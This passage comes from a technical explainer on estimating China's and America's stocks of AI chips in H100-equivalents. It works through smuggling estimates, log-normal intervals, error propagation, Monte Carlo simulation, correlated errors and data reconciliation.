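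This narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are largely independent. Several cases appear in both lists, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell how many of the chips that reporters saw on sale in China came from the largest diversion case. A more cautious method would pick one of the two distributions at random for each draw. Picking each with equal probability would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 2 million H100e, which is proportionally about as wide as the intervals of the original estimates.

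Undetected smuggling is the largest unknown. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found a median of about 25 per cent of diverted chips, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80 per cent. A trade-record study by the research group C4ADS (2026) doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it covers only six months and counts only chips that the records name explicitly. C4ADS describes its count as almost certainly too low.

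New evidence can change these estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's supply count puts total smuggling at 452,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. Its median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch equates the $2.5 billion in that case with about 141,000 H100e, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion Malaysian customs gap would equal about 180,000 H100e, just over a quarter of Epoch's smuggling estimate. This rough illustration assumes that the whole gap consists of smuggled servers with a similar mix of chips.

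### Rented capacity and the two ChinaTalk totals

Chinese companies also rent AI chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this capacity at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest part is in South-East Asia, including a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This capacity is not part of China's national stock when the stock is defined by location, but it matters a great deal for what Chinese companies can do, since it would add about 50% to the 2 million H100e in the table.

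In ChinaTalk's supply count, Zakaria added legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented capacity, and reached about 2.8 million H100e (the companion article gives his total as about 2.7 million), with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The interval's limits are close to the sums of the four parts' limits, so the interval is too wide unless the errors in all four parts move together.

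Nick Corvino wrote the companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, and started from the work that China's AI systems do:

1. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. He assumed that chips deployed for this work are busy 55 per cent of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000.
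3. He estimated that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year, based partly on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's published figure for one model. At 2,336 working hours per chip, that requires another 128,000.
4. The sum, about 558,000, is his minimum for the number of chips China must have.
5. He assumed that 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, because many are in transit, newly installed, idle or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

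The last step divides the result by 20 per cent, which multiplies it by five. The 20 per cent comes from conversations and from ranges that other people have proposed. Corvino considers anything from 10 to 30 per cent plausible, which gives a total of 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent. This range does not include any error in the workloads.

The calculation may also count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. If 20 per cent is the share of chips working, the calculation should divide only the computing power in use, which is 237,000 H100e for services plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training, or 271,000 in all. Dividing this by 0.20 gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure.

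The two totals also cover different things. Zakaria's includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino counted workloads regardless of where they run, but he scaled them up to "every chip China has ever purchased", which would exclude rented ones. If his total covers only chips that China owns, the comparable part of Zakaria's count is about 1.8 million, and the two totals no longer match.

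Even if both totals covered the same chips, their closeness would be weak evidence that either is accurate. If their ranges are 90 per cent intervals and their errors are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale, two such estimates would differ by 35 per cent or more about half the time. They would come within 4 per cent of each other, as 2.7 and 2.8 million do, only about one time in 15. The near-match is therefore mostly luck, and no reason to think either figure is accurate to within a few per cent. The two authors did not share their numbers until they had finished, which rules out deliberate adjustment, but Corvino himself notes that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

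### The American stock

According to Epoch AI's customs-based explorer, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. That share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 is about 14.4 million H100e, roughly seven times China's stock. The figures of 71 per cent for the five large owners and 75 per cent for the cluster list are similar, but they do not independently confirm the estimate because neither measures the share of all chips located in the United States.

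Epoch gives no interval with the American share. If, for illustration, the estimate of 14.4 million H100e has a standard deviation of 10 per cent, to cover errors in both the world total and the share, its 90% interval is 12.0 to 16.8 million. That is about 16 per cent either way, and a width of 4.7 million. Even if all three rows of the China table were at their lower limits, or all at their upper limits, the Chinese total would run from 1.2 to 3.3 million, a width of 2.0 million. But the Chinese range is much wider as a percentage, from 38 per cent below the central value to 62 per cent above it.

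The American interval is narrower in percentage terms because large public companies report the sales of most of the chips, and few come from smuggling or from a manufacturer that keeps its output secret. It is wider in number of chips because the stock is so large that even a modest percentage of it is many chips. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs come to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million H100e wide, slightly wider than the 1.3 million for smuggled chips, even though its upper limit is only 1.5 times its lower limit, compared with 5.5 times for smuggled chips.

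Assigning chips to the wrong country has the same lopsided effect. If an analyst counted 660,000 H100e in the United States that were actually in China, the American total would be less than 5 per cent too high, while the Chinese total would be about a third too low.

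## Turning input ranges into one interval

Each row of China's stock has its own interval, and an analyst can combine these into one with a formula or a simulation. JCGM, a joint committee of measurement and standards bodies, gives the general rules in its international guide to measurement uncertainty, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). The guide's supplement on simulation is also available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008).

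### From a reported range to a distribution

Both methods require an estimate of how large each input's error is likely to be, but most sources give only a low and a high figure. For prices and chip volumes, an analyst can usually turn these into a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed. A log-normal quantity can't be negative, and its errors are proportional, so an estimate is as likely to be twice the true value as half of it. Multiplying or dividing independent log-normal quantities also gives a log-normal result, which helps when an analyst calculates a chip count by dividing revenue by price.

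If the low figure $L$ and the high figure $H$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles, then

$$m = \sqrt{LH} \qquad\qquad s = \frac{\ln(H/L)}{3.29}$$

where $m$ is the median and $s$ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. The mean and the ordinary standard deviation follow from these:

$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{s^2/2} \qquad\qquad \text{standard deviation} = \text{mean} \times \sqrt{e^{s^2}-1}$$

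For smuggled chips, the interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e gives a median of about 680,000 and an $s$ of 0.52. The mean is about 780,000 and the standard deviation about 430,000. Epoch AI's median is 660,000, so the log-normal curve fits its result closely but not exactly.

The divisor of 3.29 applies only to a 90% interval. Epoch AI generally uses an 80% interval for its data-centre estimates, extending by a factor of 1.5 in each direction. For an Amazon site in Madison, Mississippi, that interval is 213,000 to 480,000 Trainium2 chips. An 80% interval is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so $s$ is 0.32 and the 90% interval is 190,000 to 540,000 chips.

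A log-normal distribution is less suitable for a share, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. If an analyst used one for the fraction of smuggled chips that investigators detect, with a 90% interval of 10 to 80 per cent, about 2 per cent of the distribution would be above 100 per cent. A distribution that stops at 100 per cent avoids this.

### Combining errors by formula

For a sum or a difference, the variances add, as in the error budget for the imaginary country:

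$$\sigma_Y^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots$$

For a product or a quotient, the squares of the relative errors add approximately:

$$\left(\frac{\sigma_Y}{Y}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\sigma_1}{x_1}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\sigma_2}{x_2}\right)^2 + \dots$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the standard deviation of the first input and $x_1$ is its estimated value, while $\sigma_Y$ and $Y$ are the same quantities for the result. Both formulas apply to independent errors, and correlated errors need an extra term.

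Epoch AI's model of Amazon's Trainium2 stock uses both formulas. Epoch AI estimated how many of the chips were at two large sites that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. It then divided that number by the sites' share of Anthropic's chips and by Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s. Epoch AI now relies mainly on a total that Amazon disclosed, but the model is a useful test of the formulas because its simulated result is public.

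| Input | 90% interval | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 500,000–1,000,000 | 21% |
| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 190,000–540,000 | 32% |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s | 70–85% | 6% |
| Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | 60–90% | 12% |

The central estimates for the two sites are 714,000 and 320,000 chips, totalling 1.03 million. Their standard deviations are about 150,000 and 100,000, which combine to about 180,000, or 18% of the total. Dividing by the two shares raises the relative error to $\sqrt{0.18^2 + 0.06^2 + 0.12^2}$, or about 22%. The result is 1.8 million chips, with a 90% interval of about 1.3 million to 2.6 million. Epoch AI's simulation gave 1.9 million, with an interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million.

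### A China total by formula

The following total for China is illustrative. It uses 1.2 million H100e for legal imports and domestic production combined, because Epoch AI describes the nearly 300,000 H100e in known diversion cases as roughly a quarter of that supply. The smuggling row uses the log-normal distribution worked out above. The 10 per cent standard deviation on the 1.2 million and the independence of the two errors are assumptions.

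| Source | Mean (H100e) | Standard deviation (H100e) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and domestic chips | 1,200,000 | 120,000 | 7% |
| Smuggled chips | 780,000 | 430,000 | 93% |
| **Total** | **1,980,000** | **450,000** | **100%** |

If the total were normally distributed, its 90% interval would run from 1.24 million to 2.72 million H100e. The lower limit is too low to be believable because, after subtracting 1.2 million legal and domestic chips, it leaves 40,000 for smuggling, while the smuggling interval starts at 290,000. The standard deviation of 450,000 is correct under the assumptions, but the normal curve has the wrong shape. OIML warns that the formula method may be invalid when the largest source of error is not normally distributed, as is the case here.

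### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem by using the whole distribution of each input:

1. Draw a random value for every input from its distribution.
2. Calculate the stock from those values.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Read off the 5th and 95th percentiles.

These four draws illustrate the procedure for the China total, in millions of H100e:

| Draw | Legal and domestic | Smuggled | Total |
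|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.45 | 1.79 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.65 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.92 | 2.99 |

With enough draws, the median settles at 1.89 million and the 90% interval at 1.44 million to 2.82 million. The upper limit is 930,000 above the median and the lower limit is 450,000 below it, because smuggling could be far higher than its central estimate but can't be far lower.

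The draws also provide information that a standard deviation can't. In this example, smuggled chips exceed all other chips in about 14 per cent of draws. Simulation also works for calculations that are not simple sums or products, such as limiting Huawei's output to what its scarcest part allows.

### Which input deserves more research

Smuggling contributes far more of the variance than legal and domestic chips do, so by that measure it is the better subject for more research. Halving the error in smuggling would reduce the total's standard deviation from 450,000 to about 250,000, while halving the error in legal and domestic chips would reduce it only to about 440,000.

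This ranking doesn't depend much on the assumed 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's intervals for legal and domestic chips imply a combined standard deviation of about 175,000, if their errors are independent and log-normal. With that figure, smuggling would still account for 86 per cent of the variance.

OIML recommends treating an error budget as a qualitative guide when the problem calls for simulation. It also describes rerunning the simulation with all inputs but one held fixed, a check that works for skewed inputs. Fixing smuggling at its median of 680,000 shrinks the interval for the China total to 1.68 million to 2.08 million. Fixing legal and domestic chips at 1.2 million instead gives an interval of 1.49 million to 2.80 million, almost as wide as before.

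An analyst can rank the inputs within the smuggling estimate in the same way. In the part based on diversion cases, the detection rate matters most. With a range of 10 to 80 per cent, it would account for about 90 per cent of the variance on a logarithmic scale. With the narrower range of 10 to 60 per cent that Epoch AI gives in a note, it would account for about two-thirds. The allowance for false reports would account for about 4 per cent.

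An input can account for a large share of the variance and still be hard to improve. Epoch AI bases its detection rate partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and an outsider probably couldn't measure the rate for chips directly. Checking the known cases may be more practical. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the calculation multiplies the known total by four, so removing 10,000 H100e of false reports would lower the diversion estimate by about 40,000 H100e.

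### Common mistakes

For the China total, simply adding up all the low ends and all the high ends gives 1.29 million to 3.00 million H100e. This interval is about a quarter wider than the simulated one and contains about 96 per cent of the distribution instead of 90. The excess is modest because one row dominates. With nine independent rows of equal size and equal error, the interval would be three times as wide as it should be.

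The same mistake can occur in multiplication. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make, and considers a gross margin of 75% to 80%. Combining the low ends and then the high ends gives a price range of $22,800 to $36,500. If both input ranges are independent 90% intervals, the product formula gives about $24,400 to $34,100. Epoch AI uses the wider range only as a cross-check and relies more on reported prices.

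Ignoring skew can lead to impossible results. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the smuggling estimate would imply a nearly 4 per cent chance of a negative number of smuggled chips. Treating medians as means is also a mistake. The smuggling row's mean is 100,000 H100e above its median, so an analyst who adds the median to the 1.2 million will underestimate the expected total by 100,000.

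An analyst's range is usually a judgement, and often comes without a stated probability. Epoch AI found that evidence on server racks pointed to a price of $35,000 to $40,000 per B200. If that were a 90% interval, the standard deviation would be about 4 per cent. Epoch AI preferred to treat it as a middle-50% interval, which would make the standard deviation about 10 per cent and the variance about six times as large. Repeated measurements can show how much results vary, but an analyst's guess has to be checked against outcomes. Comparing past estimates with later disclosures is one good way to do this.

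Some terms are missing from estimates because nobody has good data on them, but leaving them out treats them as exactly zero, with no error. Epoch AI entered zero for sales of Nvidia's L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, although one analyst had forecast $2 billion to $3 billion of sales in 2023. It also left out Amazon's Trainium3 for lack of evidence, and acknowledged that this might make its Trainium total too low.

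Using a rough range for a missing term is better than leaving the term out. When only the limits of a quantity are known, OIML recommends a rectangular distribution, which makes every value between the limits equally likely. Morgan Stanley had forecast production of about 180,000 Trainium3s in 2025. If the limits were set, for illustration, at zero and 180,000, the missing term would have a mean of 90,000 chips and a standard deviation of 52,000. Including it would raise the central estimate and widen the interval.

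Finally, a simulation can look more precise than the evidence behind it. Epoch AI uses 10,000 draws for its component estimates, while a 90% interval would need at least 100,000 under OIML's rule of thumb. In the China example, the upper limit would typically vary by about 18,000 H100e between runs of 10,000 draws and by about 2,000 between runs of a million. Both are tiny compared with the interval's width of 1.4 million H100e.

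More draws also can't correct a wrong input. If the true detection rate is outside the assumed range, every draw will use a wrong rate. The evidence supports little more than "1.4 million to 2.8 million H100e, most likely a little under 2 million" for the China total, even though a computer could print the median as 1,891,600.

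## Errors that move together

The China total of 1.4 million to 2.8 million H100e is based on the assumption that the errors in its rows are independent. But many errors in chip estimates share a cause. For example, if an analyst uses a price that is too high in every quarter, the chip count will be too low in every quarter, and adding up the quarters won't cancel the error.

Correlation, written $\rho$, measures how closely two errors move together. It is 0 for independent errors, 1 if the two always rise and fall in proportion, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The variance of a sum of two estimates is

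$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

With independent errors the last term is zero, and the variances simply add.

### A stock summed over many quarters

The last term matters most in a stock, because a stock is the sum of many quarters of additions. Suppose there are $n$ equal quarters, each with relative error $s$, and every pair of quarters has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum then has $n$ terms of size $s^2$, one for each quarter, and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $\rho s^2$, from the pairs. Dividing by $n^2$ and taking the square root gives the relative error of the total:

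$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

The table applies this formula to quarters that each have an error of 20 per cent, about the usual size in Epoch's sales data.

| Number of quarters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 16 | 5% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| 64 | 2.5% | 7% | 14% | 20% |

If the quarterly errors are independent, using four times as many quarters halves the relative error in the total. If their correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, going from 16 quarters to 64 barely helps, because the relative error in the total cannot fall below $s\sqrt{\rho}$, or 14 per cent, where $s$ is the relative error in each quarter.

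The 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are the sum of 16 quarterly figures. If each figure had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the 90% interval for the total would be 18.4 million to 21.6 million with independent errors. It would widen to 15.2 million to 24.8 million at a correlation of 0.5 between quarters, and to 13.4 million to 26.6 million at a correlation of 1. These intervals are illustrative and assume equal sales in every quarter.

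In practice, quarterly sales are far from equal. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If it had grown at that rate throughout, the last four of the 16 quarters would account for 62 per cent of the stock. Independent errors would then average out only as much as they would over about eight equal quarters, and the total's error would be 7 per cent instead of 5. If the quarterly errors had a correlation of 0.5, the total's error would stay at 15 per cent, because most of it is shared across quarters.

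Shared errors tend to cancel when two estimates are compared. If each estimate has a relative error $s$ and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the ratio of the estimates has a relative error of about $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. With 20 per cent errors, that is 28 per cent for independent errors, 20 per cent at a correlation of 0.5 and zero at a correlation of 1. A growth rate can therefore be more reliable than the stock figures used to calculate it, as long as the analyst made the same mistake in both periods.

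### Where shared errors come from

The ranges below come from Epoch's models. The last column shows the resulting error in the chip, wafer or H100e count if each range is taken as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale.

| Assumption | Estimates that it affects | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 price in 2024 | All four quarters of 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 8% |
| Broadcom's margin | All TPUs since its fiscal 2024 | 50–65% | 11% |
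| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Every quarter of 2024 and 2025 | $17,000–22,000 | 8% |
| CoWoS-S packaging yield | Hopper GPUs, TPUs, AMD chips and Trainium | 95–99% | 1% |
| Rated speed of the Ascend 910B | Every 910B | 280–400 trillion operations a second | 11% |

An error in an assumed price or margin affects every quarter that uses it. In January 2026, Epoch AI announced that a bug in its Nvidia code had raised prices for 2024 and 2025 above the intended levels, which lowered the estimated number of chips in both years. Fixing the bug pushed the total for H100s and H200s above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly and got almost the same total as before. In the same update, Epoch lowered the top of its range for Broadcom's margin from 70 to 65 per cent for all TPUs after fiscal 2023.

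Estimates of 3 nm wafers show the same pattern. Epoch AI's estimates were higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters of 2025, and they add up to 1.28 million wafers against 1.19 million. The annual gap of 8 per cent is about as large as the average quarterly gap. If the quarterly gaps had been independent and equally likely to go either way, some would probably have cancelled over the year.

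An error in packaging yield has little effect because the range of packaging yields is narrow. Errors in die yield matter more. If an analyst derives the yields of several chips from one estimate of TSMC's defect density, an error in that estimate will make all the yields wrong in the same direction. The error will be larger for large dies because their yield falls more as defect density rises.

Performance ratings are shared too, as with the 910B. ChinaTalk converts 1,495,352 H20s to 223,658 H100e, at about 0.15 each, but considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. Counting the two chips as equal on that basis would raise the total for the same H20s to about 1.5 million H100e.

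Sometimes the published interval barely allows for such an error. Epoch AI found no 8-bit rating for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so it assumed about twice the 16-bit rating, and its simulation draws values only between 1,500 and 1,600 trillion operations a second. That assumption affects 460,000 of the 530,000 H100e that Epoch estimates for Huawei's 2025 output. If the 8-bit rating were 1.8 times the 16-bit one, the 460,000 would fall by 10 per cent, to about 414,000, but the simulated range extends only about 3 per cent either way.

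Estimates for different companies can share errors when they rely on the same analyst firm. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis as a source for H100 prices, Blackwell rack prices, Anthropic's use of Trainium and Huawei's output. A general flaw in SemiAnalysis's methods could therefore affect the counts for Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei together, though not always in the same direction, because an inflated price lowers a chip count while an inflated production figure raises it.

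Smuggling estimates also share a source. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure for its 2025 estimate, and Epoch AI used the same work for its ranges of the number of sellers in 2024 and each seller's sales. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged how much a typical seller handles, both later estimates contain at least part of the error.

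Errors in one dataset also spread to others built on it. Epoch AI warns that any error in its chip sales figures carries over into its component estimates, and it bases its ownership figures on the same sales data. So a wrong B300 price would affect all three sets of figures.

### Errors that offset each other

Errors can also be negatively correlated. Nvidia reports its total compute revenue precisely, so if an analyst assigns too much of it to one chip generation, another must get too little. Suppose the analyst assigns $1 billion of Blackwell revenue to Hopper. At $26,000 per Hopper chip and $37,000 per B200, the analyst counts 38,000 Hopper chips too many and 27,000 B200s too few. The total is only 11,000 too high, so it is more certain than the count for either generation. Treating the two errors as independent would suggest a typical error in the total of $\sqrt{38{,}000^2 + 27{,}000^2}$,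 or about 47,000 chips.

The errors cancel less well when the stock is measured in H100e. Epoch's smuggling figures imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e. The analyst in this example would miss about 68,000 H100e of B200s and add 38,000 H100e of Hopper chips. The total would then be 29,000 H100e too low, even though the chip count is too high.

A revision of Epoch's TPU model had a much larger effect of this kind. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the production mix and Broadcom's margin, mainly because experts advised that Google switches to new TPU versions faster than the model had assumed. The estimated number of TPUs rose by 5 per cent and their total cost by 3 per cent, but their computing power rose by 36 per cent. The spending estimate kept the number of units roughly the same, while the new mix raised their average computing power.

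A simulation can include this negative correlation by making the shares sum to 100 per cent. Epoch AI does this by scaling the shares of the TPU versions in each draw of the TPU model, so a high draw for one version lowers the shares of the others. If a model drew the shares separately without scaling them, the simulated spending could be more or less than Google's TPU budget.

Errors in quarterly estimates can also offset each other. AMD disclosed that its AI chips earned over $5 billion in 2024 and over $1 billion in the second quarter, and Epoch interpolated the third and fourth quarters at about $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion. If the annual total is right and the third-quarter figure is $200 million too high, the other quarters must be $200 million too low in total. For 2025, Epoch had no comparable annual disclosure and estimated the AI share of AMD's data-centre revenue quarter by quarter,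 so errors in those estimates could add up.

Timing errors mostly cancel over a year, because assigning a wafer to the wrong quarter can distort that quarter's estimate without changing the annual total much. In Epoch AI's component model, the four designers' estimated use of CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025 exceeded total supply in a meaningful share of simulation draws, which is impossible. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI puts the probability of use exceeding supply at about zero.

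### Shared and private parts

A simple way to model positive correlation is to split each error into a part that all the estimates share and a part that is private to each. If $s$ is the error of one quarter and $\rho$ the correlation between quarters, the variances of the two parts are

$$\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 = \rho s^2 \qquad\qquad \sigma_{\text{private}}^2 = (1-\rho)s^2$$

Only the private part averages out, so the relative error of a total over $n$ equal quarters is

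$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{private}}^2}{n}}$$

With an error of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the shared part and the private part of the error each have a standard deviation of 14.1 per cent. Over 16 quarters the private part shrinks to 3.5 per cent and the shared part stays at 14.1, which gives a combined error of 14.6 per cent. The correlation formula gives the same result, but the split shows that more quarters of data can reduce only the private part.

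A Monte Carlo simulation should draw each input shared across quarters, such as Broadcom's margin or a chip's rating, once at the start of each run. It should draw inputs specific to one quarter, such as the product mix, separately for each quarter, and then add up the quarters within the run.

The percentiles for a total have to be calculated after summing. Epoch AI's data table lists a 5th and a 95th percentile for each chip and period, but these don't determine the interval for a total. A reader who combines the rows as if they were independent will understate the effect of a shared price and overstate the effect of a misjudged product mix.

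In Epoch AI's resale estimate of smuggling, the error in total sales can depend heavily on whether sellers' errors are independent or shared. The estimate's 95% interval for the sales of one grey-market seller is 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If that range is log-normal, the standard deviation for one seller is about 140 per cent of the mean. With 75 sellers, roughly the middle of the range for 2024, drawing each seller's volume independently would reduce the error in total sales to about 16 per cent. Drawing one average volume and applying it to every seller would leave the error at 140 per cent. Both figures are illustrative and hold the number of sellers fixed. Epoch AI judged the range from independent draws unrealistically narrow and the range from a single draw unrealistically wide, so it gave the sellers a shared market shock plus variation of their own.

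Splitting a year into more periods creates a similar problem. Epoch divided 2025 into the months before, during and after the American ban on H20 sales, but treated 2024 as one period. With independent draws, the interval for 2025 would have been narrower simply because the year was split into three. Epoch therefore applied one random shock to all three periods and set its size so that 2025 had the same proportional spread as 2024. Switching from annual to quarterly periods without new evidence shouldn't narrow the interval, which is a useful test for any model of a stock.

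The published totals also give a hint about the correlation between the two years:

| Period | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| Both years, as published | 663,000 | 294,000–1,593,000 |
| Both years, if independent | about 680,000 | about 310,000–1,480,000 |
| Both years, if fully correlated | about 640,000 | 253,000–1,708,000 |

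The last two rows are illustrative calculations from log-normal curves fitted to the annual intervals. The published interval lies between them and is consistent with a correlation of roughly 0.3. The exact number isn't reliable, because a small departure from the log-normal shape would change it.

### Price draws in Epoch's Nvidia model

For Nvidia's chips, the main question is how often the simulation draws a new price. Epoch AI's methodology gives one price range for the H100 and H200 in each year but does not specify whether a run draws one price for the year or a new price for each quarter. The choice does not affect the interval for a single quarter, but it greatly changes the interval for a total.

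The next table shows the difference for 4 million chips sold in equal numbers over 12 quarters. It uses the errors estimated earlier for the third quarter of 2024, 7.5 per cent from price and 9.7 per cent in total. It assumes that all errors except the price error are independent from quarter to quarter.

| How often the simulation draws a price | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
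| Every quarter | 2.8% | 3.82m–4.19m |
| Once a year | 4.7% | 3.70m–4.32m |
| Once for all three years | 7.7% | 3.52m–4.54m |

The last interval is nearly three times as wide as the first. Which one is right depends on what the price range represents. Epoch's range mostly reflects uncertainty about Nvidia's average price, because press reports disagree about what Nvidia charged. An analyst who misjudged that average in January will probably still have it wrong in October. A new draw each quarter would be appropriate if the range instead described how the average price fluctuates from quarter to quarter.

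Drawing one price per year therefore seems better than drawing one per quarter, and part of the error should also carry over between years, because the same firms and the same doubts about server revenue affect each year's range. If Epoch's code draws a new price each quarter, its intervals for single quarters could be sound, but any interval it calculates for the cumulative Nvidia stock would be too narrow. Epoch publishes the code, so a user could run it with both yearly and quarterly draws.

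Errors in the prices of the B200 and B300 can also move together within a single quarter. Epoch treated the B300's premium of 10 to 20 per cent over the B200 as independent of the B200's price, so most of the uncertainty in the B300's price comes from uncertainty in the B200's. If the ranges for the B200's price and the premium are both 90% intervals, the correlation between the two chips' prices is about 0.94. For equal numbers of the two chips, the price error in the total is 7.4 per cent with that correlation, but 5.3 per cent if the simulation draws the two prices independently.

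The width of Epoch's interval for Google's TPUs is weak evidence that each run of the model draws Broadcom's margin once, rather than anew for every quarter. The interval, 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11 per cent. Uncertainty in the margin would contribute 11 per cent by itself with a single draw, but only about 4 per cent with quarterly draws if sales grew 2.5-fold a year. Quarterly draws remain possible because errors in the product mix could also have widened the interval.

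### When the correlation is unknown

Analysts can rarely measure these correlations, since that would take many past estimates and the true figures to compare them with. They can instead run the model once with a low correlation and once with a high one, and publish both intervals if they differ much.

Correlation between errors only moderately affects the uncertainty in the illustrative China total. The standard deviation is 120,000 H100e for legal and domestic chips and 430,000 for smuggled ones. These errors might be negatively correlated if the analyst counted some smuggled chips as legal purchases, or positively correlated if both estimates used performance ratings that were too high. The total's standard deviation is about 380,000 H100e at a correlation of −0.5, 450,000 at zero and 500,000 at 0.5. Smuggling accounts for most of the error in every case. Correlation matters far more for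 a stock built from 16 similar quarters.

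## Reconciling estimates that disagree

Estimates of a chip stock usually disagree, so an analyst has to decide how far to adjust each one. Chemical engineers have the same problem. The flow meters in a plant all have errors, so the measured flow into a tank rarely equals the measured flow out, even when the true flows match. Engineers solve this with data reconciliation. They adjust all the measurements until the flows balance, changing the least reliable ones most. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (Narasimhan and Bhatt, 2015) traces the method to the early 1950s.

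### The smallest adjustments that balance

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the standard calculation. It starts from two equations:

$$y = x + e \qquad\qquad Ax = 0$$

where

- $y$ is the list of measured values;
- $x$ is the list of true values;
- $e$ is the list of errors, which average zero;
- $A$ is a table with one row for each balance, in which an inflow has the coefficient +1, an outflow −1, and anything else 0.

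Reconciliation finds the values $\hat{x}$ that satisfy the balances and make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \frac{(y_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of measurement $i$. The sum divides each squared adjustment by that measurement's variance, so adjusting a reliable figure adds more to the sum than adjusting an unreliable one by the same amount.

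That sum applies to independent errors. The general solution also allows for correlated ones:

$$\hat{x} = y - \Sigma A^T (A \Sigma A^T)^{-1} A y$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each error and the covariance of each pair of errors, and $Ay$ is the list of imbalances. With one balance and independent errors, the formula adjusts each figure by a share of the imbalance equal to that figure's share of the total variance.

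Flows implied a closing stock of 1.7 million H100e for the imaginary country in the earlier example. Suppose that a survey of its data centres gives 2.1 million, with a standard deviation of 250,000, and that the errors are independent. The two estimates differ by 400,000 H100e.

| Item | Estimate (H100e) | Standard deviation | Adjustment | Reconciled value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | +86,000 | 1,086,000 |
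| Domestic production | 300,000 | 90,000 | +31,000 | 331,000 |
| Imports | 500,000 | 100,000 | +38,000 | 538,000 |
| Exports | 50,000 | 10,000 | −400 | 49,600 |
| Retirements | 50,000 | 30,000 | −3,500 | 46,500 |
| Closing stock, from the survey | 2,100,000 | 250,000 | −240,000 | 1,860,000 |

(The reconciled values balance apart from rounding.)

Reconciliation closes 60 per cent of the gap by adjusting the survey figure, because it is the least certain. The reconciled closing stock has a standard deviation of 158,000, lower than the 204,000 for the flow-based estimate or the 250,000 for the survey. Reconciliation also revises the opening stock, even though the survey did not measure it.

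### The global test

Reconciliation can make any set of figures balance, including figures that contain a serious mistake. Engineers therefore test whether the imbalances are too large to be chance. The global test uses the statistic

$$\chi^2 = r^T (A\Sigma A^T)^{-1} r$$

where $r = Ay$ is the list of imbalances before any adjustment. The result equals the minimised sum from the reconciliation. If the errors are normal and their stated sizes are right, it follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. Chance alone would push it above 3.84 in 5 per cent of cases with one balance, above 5.99 with two, and above 7.81 with three.

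For the imaginary country, the imbalance of 400,000 H100e has a standard deviation of 323,000. The ratio of the two is 1.24, and squaring it gives a $\chi^2$ of 1.5, well below the threshold of 3.84. The survey estimate would have had to differ from 1.7 million by more than about 630,000 H100e, or 37 per cent, to fail the test, so with errors this large a pass is only weak evidence that the estimates agree.

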